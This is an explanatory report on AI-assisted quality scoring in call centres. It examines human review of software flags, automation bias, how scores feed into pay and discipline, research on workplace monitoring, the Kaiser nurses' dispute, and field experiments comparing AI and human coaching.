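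A team would have to listen to about 2,400 unflagged calls, which would take 400 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the ten missed breaches. If a centre investigates only flagged calls, nearly every breach it knows about will be one that the software caught, so the software will seem to miss almost nothing.

Using software to select calls for review can be unfair to workers even if reviewers judge every call correctly. Suppose two call handlers make the same number of mistakes, but the software flags one handler's calls twice as often, perhaps because it transcribes that person's accented speech less accurately. Reviewers will listen to more of that handler's calls and so find more real mistakes.

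Anchoring and the extra work of disagreeing affect the calls that people do open. About 203 of the 240 flags that the team opens in random order are wrong. If confirming a flag takes one click but rejecting it requires a two-minute written explanation, rejecting the wrong flags will take nearly seven of the team's 40 hours. A tired reviewer can save that time by confirming them instead.

### Professionals and their AI advisers

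The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. Professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

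About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded an applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the advice still affected whom they favoured. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead.

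Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The finding suggests that an AI can pass on its bias even to people who don't trust it much. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading, but the study doesn't support unaided judgement either, since the professionals who decided alone also discriminated and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

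The generic AI also predicted performance more accurately than the other AI (91 per cent against 85 in hiring), so people whose pay depended on results had some reason to follow it. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A supervisor with a sales target could face the same conflict over a score that rewards selling.

Anchoring can be much stronger when the judgement is difficult. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

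The effect may have little to do with machines. In another experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. So a supervisor might follow a colleague's wrong score as readily as the software's.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when disagreeing with an AI takes more effort. They asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The extra step made people accept more wrong figures but reject fewer right ones, so overall accuracy did not fall (68 per cent with the extra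 step, 66 per cent without it).

If supervisors must justify every change to a score, they will probably make fewer careless changes, but they will also leave more undeserved fails on call handlers' records. Whether the requirement is worthwhile for a contact centre depends on which of these mistakes does more harm.

The type of error mattered far more than the extra step. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. Similarly, a supervisor may notice that the software misheard a date but overlook that it failed a call handler on an item that didn't apply. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference,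 though it was only £0.75.

These experiments don't give a single rate of automation bias that a contact centre could apply to its supervisors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found that three right or three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks. A supervisor who knows the team and has used the same software for months could be more alert than these participants, or much less alert.

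### Whether a human reviewer improves accuracy

Even if people follow bad advice, they may do better with an AI than without one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

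One set of experiments in their analysis shows both patterns. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time on the reviews, and people working with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time, less than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and working with the AI raised that to 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, supervisors may improve the scores for items they judge better than the software does and worsen the scores for the rest.

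Newer AI has not removed the problem, though for a time it seemed that it might. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The same three researchers then used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

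The 2026 results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. But it fits the missed-disclosure case well, because a supervisor is probably more useful checking whether the customer received the terms by email than marking the same transcript a second time.

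There is a serious case against giving people the last word. Human assessors disagree with each other, have biases and sometimes discount good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A call handler whose supervisor bears a grudge might well prefer the software's verdict. There are other reasons to want a person in charge, such as having someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. But a firm that defends human review as more accurate needs evidence that its own reviewers improve the results.

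### Green's objection and a trial in the courts

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the assumption that people can judge an algorithm's output well. Most research contradicts this. People judge the output badly and often override it in the wrong cases. Police officers in London believed matches from a facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

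Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm. The promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem safe, which reduces the pressure to fix or withdraw it. It also shifts blame onto the people who use the algorithm. After a faulty facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although police leaders and vendors had chosen to introduce the system.

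Green gives the example of a criminal case in Wisconsin, where the state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court then upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score can improve outcomes only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any. The same applies to a contact centre that describes its scores as mere support for managers. If the scores affect who gets coaching or a bonus, the centre has to show that they are good enough for that purpose.

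Green proposes that an agency should justify its choice of algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. He does not want to leave decisions to algorithms.

At least one trial has since produced evidence of that kind. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for judgment against people who have not responded to a debt claim. Its attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment after human review without AI. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded.

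The researchers built an assistant that finds relevant quotations in a case file, confirms that they appear there, and then recommends whether a requirement is met. The user can open the original page with the quotation highlighted. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 per cent less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some where unaided students judged correctly. On six of seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though this may be due to chance.

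The quotations may have helped because they made checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces it. For a contact centre, these findings favour giving supervisors a short clip of the relevant exchange rather than a paragraph of fluent reasoning, and having them listen before they see the score.

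The trial is weaker evidence about a supervisor who works through a list of flags. The students reviewed every requirement in every case, including those the assistant considered satisfied, so the assistant could anchor them but could not keep them from seeing a case. They also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what the court's attorneys have. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), one of the problems Green raised in the Financial Times is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The trial shows that well-designed review can work when people have time for it, and Green mainly objects to policies that take this for granted.

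### What a low override rate can mean

To check whether its supervisors are really making the decisions, a centre may first look at the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. Green reports that several policy documents treat very frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that a decision is in effect automated. But the override rate is hard to interpret because it depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how carefully people check. In each row below, reviewers change 50 of 1,000 verdicts, an override rate of 5 per cent.

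| AI and reviewer | Wrong verdicts before review | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 250 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Accurate AI, reviewer who changes verdicts at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |

A higher override rate would not necessarily be better. If managers set a target for overrides, supervisors could meet it by changing verdicts at random, as in the last row.

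The override rate is more informative if the centre knows how accurate the AI is. At the middle threshold in the 10,000-call example, careful reviewers would reject about 85 per cent of the 585 flags. Reviewers who rejected only 5 per cent would confirm at least 466 false ones. But if half of all calls contained a breach, 95 per cent of the same software's flags would be correct, and an override rate of 5 per cent would be about right.

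Review time is not a much better guide. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, although those who spent longer on the whole task were somewhat more accurate after the researchers allowed for other differences. To tell a careful reviewer from an inattentive one, a centre needs some calls whose right answer it already knows. It also needs to check calls the system didn't flag, since calls that nobody reviews don't count towards the override rate.

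## Quality scores, pay and discipline

Once a supervisor has confirmed or changed a score, it is added to the call handler's other results for the month. The employer may use the monthly figure to set a bonus, rank a team or issue a warning. Whether managers really make the decisions, as Co-op says they do, depends on how the employer uses the score after the call.

### From one call to a monthly average

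When software scores every call, each correction a supervisor makes changes the average score less, even if supervisors check as carefully as before. Suppose a call handler takes 400 calls a month and the software scores each one out of 100. The supervisor listens to ten and finds that each was scored 20 points too low. Correcting all ten raises the monthly average by half a point (10 × 20 ÷ 400). When supervisors scored five calls a month by hand, correcting one call by 20 points changed the average by four points.

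If the supervisor picked those ten calls at random, the software is probably marking most of the handler's calls too low, and the whole average needs to change. A supervisor who can edit only one score at a time can't make that change.

Centres try to keep their assessors consistent through calibration. Several assessors score the same call separately, compare their results and agree on how to apply each criterion. When one assessor is software, the centre can settle a disagreement either by changing the software's instructions or by asking people to score as the software does. Asking people to adapt is quicker, but supervisors who have learned to score like the software are no longer much of a check on it.

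Calibration can also change what a score means. If the centre applies a criterion more strictly from April, a call handler whose work hasn't changed will score lower in April than in March. A switch from human to automated scoring can have the same effect. In the UK study of telecoms and finance call centres described in Social Europe, some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after their employers introduced sentiment analysis. Stricter scoring could explain the drops, as could software that processes their speech poorly. Either way, an employer that keeps its old bonus target after the switch cuts workers' pay without deciding to.

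A call handler who disputes a score has to know how the centre calculated it and find somebody who can change it before the payroll closes. The UK researchers found that many managers had only a limited understanding of the algorithms, so even a manager with the power to correct a score may be unable to explain it. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its telecoms and financial services members in 2024. Its *T&FS* page reports that 87 per cent didn't know what data their employer collected about them, and some 95 per cent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. The union has an interest in such figures because it campaigns for more say over these systems, but they are consistent with what the researchers heard.

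Handlers can correct isolated scoring mistakes by challenging single calls, but such challenges are nearly useless against a consistent error. If the software scores a handler four points too low on average, the handler loses 1,600 points over 400 calls a month. Recovering them would take 80 successful challenges a month, each worth 20 points.

### When a pay formula uses the score

Union representatives told the UK researchers that sentiment measures could affect up to 40 per cent of variable pay, the part of a wage that depends on results. In a centre where variable pay is worth up to £250 a month, the formula might be:

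*Variable pay = £250 × (0.4 × sentiment score + 0.6 × score for other results) ÷ 100*

If a bonus pays £1 for each point of a sentiment score, a score that is ten points too low costs the call handler £10. Many bonuses have a threshold instead. If the employer pays the £100 sentiment part of the bonus only to people who score at least 85, an error of one point can cost the call handler the full £100.

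With either formula, nobody has to decide an individual handler's pay. Managers adopted the formula as a general rule, and the payroll department applies it. The supervisor may keep the formal right to change the software's advisory score, but if she doesn't change it before payday, it determines part of the handler's wage. Some employers may let managers adjust a bonus afterwards, though a manager who does so probably has to justify the exception.

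Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* advertises that customers can move evaluation scores and sentiment data into outside reporting tools. Someone who sees an average score of 84 there may not know that the handler is disputing the scores for a dozen of the calls it includes.

Employers were paying people by score before language models existed. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 people in 2022 and early 2023, 22 of them in the UK at BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. One worker in Greece described a bonus that combined automatically generated statistics with two evaluations a week by a supervisor who listened to calls. Automated QA can replace the supervisor's evaluations without any change to the bonus formula.

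### What the UK study can establish

Workers can report fairly reliably whether their voices are constantly recorded, and the UK survey's figure for this is 81.3 per cent. Whether the figure holds across both industries depends on who answered. The researchers don't appear to have published a full paper yet, and they don't explain in their article how they recruited participants or how many people declined.

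The rest comes mainly from interviews with union representatives at eight call centres. Representatives are reliable on formal matters, such as whether a bonus scheme includes sentiment, but less so on how often the scores are wrong, because members bring them complaints and seldom report a fair score. The 40 per cent is the top of the range they described, so it doesn't show what a typical worker stands to lose. Many representatives also suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff, although developers and managers typically assured employees that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Interviews can't settle that disagreement, because doing so would require comparing scores for similar calls by different speakers.

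The study's most useful finding is that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. The right to a correction could plausibly have caused the difference, but employers that grant it may also pay better or set easier targets. A stronger test would introduce the right in some teams before others and compare them. Even a clear result would show only how fair the scoring feels to workers. They might be content with a correction process that leaves most errors in place, especially if they can't see the errors.

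### The manager behind the number

Dencik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about managers. Their interviewees disliked the constant measurement but mostly blamed the people who used it. A BT worker explained that his "adherence", the measure of how closely he kept to his schedule, fell if he took a break one or two minutes late or if a call overran by a few minutes. Others said the harm from such a figure depended on whether the supervisor insisted on it. Supervisors could change which statistics they watched from month to month, and one interviewee who had worked as a supervisor said directors' latest worries determined where the pressure fell.

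This discretion lets a sympathetic supervisor ignore a bad figure that has an innocent cause, but it also lets a hostile one go looking for a bad figure. One BT interviewee described an older colleague whose cases took longer because he listened to the customer before starting the work. The company eventually "managed out" the man, pressuring him until he left. Another interviewee said an acquaintance in human resources had admitted that managers who wanted to get rid of somebody would find a reason in the system. This claim is second-hand, but many employers now have the means to do it.

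The researchers argue that debates about algorithmic management should focus less on the technology and more on business models and workplace relationships. Their evidence only partly supports this, because many of the BT interviewees were union members, recruited partly through union contacts, and some of those in Greece moderated social media or analysed data instead of taking calls. The timing is a more important limitation, because in 2022 a supervisor often still did the evaluation, so it made sense for a worker to blame the supervisor for a bad one. When a language model scores every call, a fair-minded supervisor may pass on an unfair score without knowing it.

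### Finding errors to justify a warning

Even an accurate record can be unfair if an employer uses it selectively to discipline a worker. Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre unions at McMaster University in Canada, told Isaacs (2026) in *Angry callers, complex calls* that when a manager wanted to dismiss a unionised worker over a bad call, the union could once point to poor training, or to good statistics for the rest of the year. Now the manager can search transcripts for every error the worker has made. O'Brady says managers might target someone who complained about conditions or took a lot of leave, and that arbitrators, who rule on disputed dismissals, often don't recognise that the evidence is targeted.

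Suppose every call handler in a centre makes a serious mistake on 1 per cent of calls. At 400 calls a month, that is 48 mistakes a year each. A supervisor who listens to five calls a month hears 60 a year and will more often than not hear no serious mistake at all. A search of all 4,800 transcripts could find the full 48, and a file of 48 proven errors looks like grounds for dismissal. It proves nothing about whether this person is worse than the others, who would have files just as thick if anyone had searched. An arbitrator should therefore ask for the results of the same search on comparable colleagues. Checking that the errors are real, which is what human review usually means, wouldn't expose the problem. (Some union agreements limit the use of monitoring data for discipline.)

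O'Brady's account describes what unions report and gives no count of such dismissals. Full records can also protect workers. A handler accused of rudeness on one call can point to thousands of polite ones, if the employer has kept the records and has to hand them over.

### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente runs telephone lines on which nurses assess symptoms and advise patients. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup, for *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time counts towards a monthly score. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, had accompanied colleagues to meetings at which managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length, but had not seen anyone dismissed for this.

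Kaiser denies that it uses average handle time (average call length) to assess performance or that it enforces call-time metrics. It says people review and oversee any tools that support its quality assurance. It declined to discuss its internal systems in detail.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A manager can question a nurse about a long call even if the official scorecard has no item for length, and a scorecard can penalise behaviour that makes calls long. Pa Vue, another nurse and union representative, recalled losing marks for repeating advice to a patient who might have had heart trouble. Other evidence fits the denial less well. The union National Nurses United has described a memo to a Kaiser advice nurse, headed "Verbal warning", which criticised her for long average call times and too few calls per hour compared with regional averages. The memo may predate Kaiser's present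 policy, and the union is a party to the dispute, but a written warning is better evidence than a recollection. Kaiser could settle much of the argument by publishing the scorecard.

The nurses' most serious claim is that scoring affects how they treat patients. One nurse realised that an elderly caller who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis needed someone to talk to, but comforted her only briefly for fear of a lower score. Sanchez stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, though she thought the call could spoil her average for weeks. One long call has a smaller effect than that. For a nurse who averages 15 minutes over 100 calls, an hour-long call adds less than half a minute. It could still push a nurse who is close to a limit over it, and nurses who don't know the formula have to guess at the effect, which is enough to change what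 they do on a call.

There is little evidence on whether patients are harmed. A request for state records in 2024 turned up no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. This is weak reassurance, because a patient who gets a brief answer won't know that the nurse wanted to say more.

AI plays a smaller part in this dispute than the publicity suggests, since measuring a call's length doesn't require it. The nurses say Kaiser did test an AI tool that rated empathy and tone, from summer to November 2024, and one said that it graded them wrongly "all the time". They also describe software that tries to predict each day whether they are being unproductive. Nurses have the formal authority to overrule software recommendations, but Vue has also seen them receive lower scores for doing so on the basis of their own professional opinion.

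### Monitoring, stress and autonomy

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from studies of electronic monitoring at work. Its results are correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour such as loafing (0.09). It had practically no relationship with performance (−0.01), which employers commonly give as the reason for monitoring.

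A correlation of 0.11 is small, and would mean that monitoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between workers. But judging by the variation that Siegel and colleagues report, the true correlation would range from roughly −0.2 in some settings to almost 0.5 in others. The average correlation with stress was 0.27 in studies where the monitoring system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it did not. The correlation with job satisfaction was also more negative with feedback (−0.31 against −0.10). This is worrying for automated QA, which exists to produce feedback, though the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

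Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, also found no gain in performance from monitoring without an explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively. The same team later published *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023) in a psychology journal.

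Newer findings are less uniform. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (2025), Zhang, Sun and Jin collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring went with better performance, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their abilities. One study of that size shouldn't outweigh the 32 samples on performance in the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, but an average of zero can include workplaces where monitoring helps. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden surveyed 435 people in Europe who do small online jobs. Algorithmic surveillance went with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, especially where workers felt that it judged them without regard to context. The nurses raise the same objection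 when they say that a call through an interpreter often takes 30 minutes or more.

Nearly all of this research has difficulty separating the effects of monitoring from those of the working conditions that accompany it. *Making call center jobs better*, a survey of 2,100 unionised US workers, lists tightly controlled schedules and intense performance pressure alongside monitoring as typical of call centres. Any of these could cause the stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress in real workplaces (0.16) but none in laboratories (0.00). Either short experiments miss an effect that builds up over months, or some of the stress in workplaces has other causes. Half of the studies they analysed date from 2009 or earlier, and the studies generally compare monitored workers with unmonitored ones. A contact centre that already records every call is instead choosing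 between having a person listen to a few calls and having software score them all.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) comes closer to that choice. In two of its four experiments, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while monitored by either a research assistant or an "AI", which was really an account the researchers controlled. After three minutes, everyone received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas, and then worked alone. In the first of these experiments, students under the AI came up with 6.1 ideas on average, against 8.4 for those under a person, and 31 per cent of them criticised the monitoring, against 7 per cent. The assistant had delivered the message aloud and the AI in writing, so the researchers repeated the experiment with written messages for both. The gap in ideas narrowed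 but remained (6.2 against 7.7). Students under the AI also felt they had less autonomy, but this didn't explain why they produced fewer ideas.

In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy if an algorithm analysed the calls (2.5 on a seven-point scale) than if a person did (2.9). When the purpose was to give them feedback for their own development, the difference disappeared. Their wish to leave the job also depended more on the purpose of the analysis than on whether an algorithm or a person did it.

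These experiments support the Co-op employee's feeling that being scored by software is different from having somebody listen in. They are less informative about Co-op's own arrangement, because participants faced either an algorithm or a person, never both, and couldn't challenge the result. Reactions during a few minutes of brainstorming may also be a poor guide to how people respond after a year, by which time they may have got used to the software or lost a bonus because of it.

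### Every call or a handful

The statistical case for scoring every call is good. *Brightens the Pharmacy Experience for Customers and Staff*, a case study by the vendor NICE Systems, reports that 300 workers at Kaiser's pharmacy call centre in Northern California handled about 2.5 million contacts a year, and that a small team reviewed two calls per worker per month. The team therefore reviewed two of the nearly 700 contacts each worker handled in an average month.

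Suppose a call handler's work deserves 88 on average, the bonus requires 85, and scores for individual calls have a standard deviation of 12 points. The chance of missing the bonus in a given month then depends on how many calls count and on whether the scorer is accurate:

| Calls scored per month | Accurate scorer | Scorer who marks this handler 4 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 57% |
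| 400 | Almost 0 | 95% |

An accurate reviewer who hears five calls a month will wrongly deny this handler a bonus three or four times a year because of an unlucky sample. Accurate software that scores all 400 calls will almost never do so. But if the software is slightly too harsh on this handler, perhaps because of an accent, the handler will miss the bonus in about eleven months out of twelve. A supervisor with the same bias does less damage, because the handler will sometimes get the bonus through a lucky sample. The handler may also get a different supervisor, whereas the same software usually scores every team.

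Scoring every call is therefore fairer if the software's consistent errors are small compared with the random errors that come from scoring only a sample. But it doesn't help a worker whose employer measures the wrong thing. If nurses were judged on call length, for example, a nurse whose patients often need interpreters would look slow however many calls were scored.

An employer can test for consistent errors by having a supervisor score a few random calls without seeing the software's result. The comparison won't prove which scorer is right, but it will show which scores to investigate. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across calls, five calls leave a standard error of about 4.5 points, too large to reveal a four-point bias against one person. Sixty calls, a year's worth at five a month, reduce it to about 1.3. By then the handler in the example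 could have lost eleven bonuses, which is a strong reason to keep a new system's scores out of pay decisions during its first year.

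## Coaching

An employer that keeps automated scores out of pay decisions can still use them for coaching, where mistakes usually do less harm. Researchers have also tested AI feedback in field experiments with real staff and customers, so the evidence on coaching is better than the evidence on pay or discipline.

### Five decisions about one call handler

When a call handler often interrupts customers, someone has to decide whether she needs coaching, which skill to work on, which calls to use as evidence, who should give her the feedback and, some weeks later, whether the coaching helped. AI can inform all five decisions and could make most of them, though not equally well.

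Some centres let software suggest whom to coach. AmplifAI's *How a Top 5 US Financial Services Company Saved $380K*, a vendor's case study, describes recommendations that give each team leader a handler to coach and a behaviour to work on that week. Team leaders are free to choose someone else, but a busy one may just follow the recommendations, and a handler who is never recommended may get no coaching.

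Choosing which skill to coach is harder because software measures behaviour, while good coaching deals with its cause. If the phone system records the two speakers separately, software can easily count the moments when both are talking. Some of these will be the handler saying "I see", and others will come from a delay on a mobile line. Some real interruptions are useful, such as stopping a customer who starts reading out a card number that the centre must not record. A handler who does interrupt too much may be nervous, think she already knows the answer, or be trying to keep her calls short because her manager complains about long ones. Practice in listening won't help much in the last case. A supervisor can find out which reason applies by asking her.

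AI is most clearly useful for finding evidence. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) describes how trainers at a large European financial company used to prepare for coaching. They picked three calls per handler, at random or by length, and replaced any that seemed unsuitable. Trainers and handlers both told the researchers that the calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about the selection. Rare problems were especially easy to miss. Questions about unemployment took the longest to deal with, almost 15 minutes on average, but they made up only 1 per cent of calls, so three random calls had about a 3 per cent chance of including one.

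Software can find every such call, but it can also pick out the handler's three worst calls of the month and make them look typical. A fair selection would include some ordinary calls, and preferably one in which she let the customer finish speaking.

Finally, scoring every call makes it much easier to tell whether coaching worked. Suppose handlers' true average scores vary around 85 with a standard deviation of 4 points, and scores for single calls vary around each handler's average with a standard deviation of 12. A handler whose five reviewed calls average 75 one month will probably score about 81 the next month without coaching, because much of the low result was bad luck. A supervisor who coaches the lowest scorers will therefore see most of them improve whatever she tells them. If accurate software scores 400 calls, a handler who averages 75 will probably score about 75 again, so a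 rise to 81 would probably be a real improvement.

A better score after coaching might still not mean better service. A handler can learn to pause for two seconds after every sentence, which would reduce interruptions but irritate customers. Customers' ratings or repeat calls are a better check than the score that prompted the coaching.

### An AI coach, a human coach or both

*Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared AI coaches with human ones in three randomised field experiments. The AI was an older kind of system that used deep learning and speech analytics to examine sales conversations and generate advice.

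In the first experiment, 429 sales staff received training from either an AI coach or a human one. Middle-ranked staff gained the most from having an AI coach instead of a human, while the weakest and strongest gained little. In their summary for the American Marketing Association, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) write that the weakest staff gained little because they got more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest because they were the most averse to taking advice from an AI.

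The researchers then restricted the amount of feedback for a new group of 100 low-ranked staff, whose performance improved substantially. This remedy is easy to apply, and the result suggests that an AI coach can give too much feedback. A handler who interrupts, forgets to verify addresses and speaks too fast may do better if asked to work on one of these problems this week instead of all three.

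In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 451 low-ranked and high-ranked staff to an AI coach, a human coach or a combination in which managers passed on the AI's feedback. Low-ranked and high-ranked staff both performed better with the combination than with either coach alone, and the low-ranked staff gained more from it.

This is good evidence for putting a person between the software and the worker. But the experiment left out middle-ranked staff, who had gained most from the AI coach, so it doesn't show that the combination is best for everybody. Luo and colleagues also attribute the managers' contribution to their communication skills, and a manager who explains the software's findings tactfully isn't necessarily checking whether they are true. A centre could copy this arrangement exactly and still let the software decide the entire content of the coaching.

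### What happens when staff know that an AI wrote the feedback

Staff may do worse with an AI coach because its advice is bad or because they dislike the idea of being coached by AI. An ordinary trial can't separate these explanations, because the people who get AI feedback know they are getting it. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed an experiment that separated the two explanations by misleading half of the participants about where their feedback came from.

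The participants were 265 recent recruits at a financial services company who phoned customers about overdue debts, 100 calls a day. Every day for a month, either an AI or one of six experienced managers assessed five of each recruit's calls. The recruit then received an email that quoted each mistake and suggested better wording. The company decided at random whether the AI or a manager would write the feedback and, independently, which of the two the email would name as its source. The table shows how much the average recruit in each group collected per day, in local currency.

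| | Recruits told that an AI wrote the feedback | Recruits told that a manager wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote it | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Overall, recruits with AI-written feedback collected 12.9 per cent more than those with feedback from managers. Recruits who believed an AI had written their feedback collected 5.4 per cent less than those who believed a manager had. The group that received AI feedback under a manager's name did best, but an employer can't get that result without deceiving its staff. When recruits were told the true source, those with AI feedback collected about 7 per cent more than those with feedback from managers.

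The company limited the AI to the same five calls a day as the managers, so its better results did not come from examining more calls. The AI found about 24 mistakes per email, against 11 for the managers, and made more suggestions for correcting each one. Tong and colleagues count this as higher quality, probably rightly in this case, since the AI had an error rate below 1 per cent in pilot testing and the recruits who followed its advice collected more money. But the average AI email contained about 45 suggestions, the kind of volume that overwhelmed the weakest staff in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Some recruits could have given up reading the emails without this showing in the average for all recruits.

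In a survey afterwards, recruits who thought their feedback came from an AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues treat the worry as a misperception, because the company was using the system to help staff, not replace them. But they also cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI replacements, so the worry had some basis. An employer could reduce the loss by telling recruits clearly what it plans for their jobs, if those plans are reassuring.

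The harm from naming the AI appeared among recruits with up to about three months at the company, but not among longer-serving staff. The researchers suggest giving AI feedback to experienced staff and leaving novices to human managers. That is a lot to conclude from small groups, and nobody in the experiment had been at the company for more than seven months. The suggestion also fits awkwardly with the finding by Luo and colleagues that the strongest staff were the most averse to AI, although high-ranked sellers aren't always long-serving.

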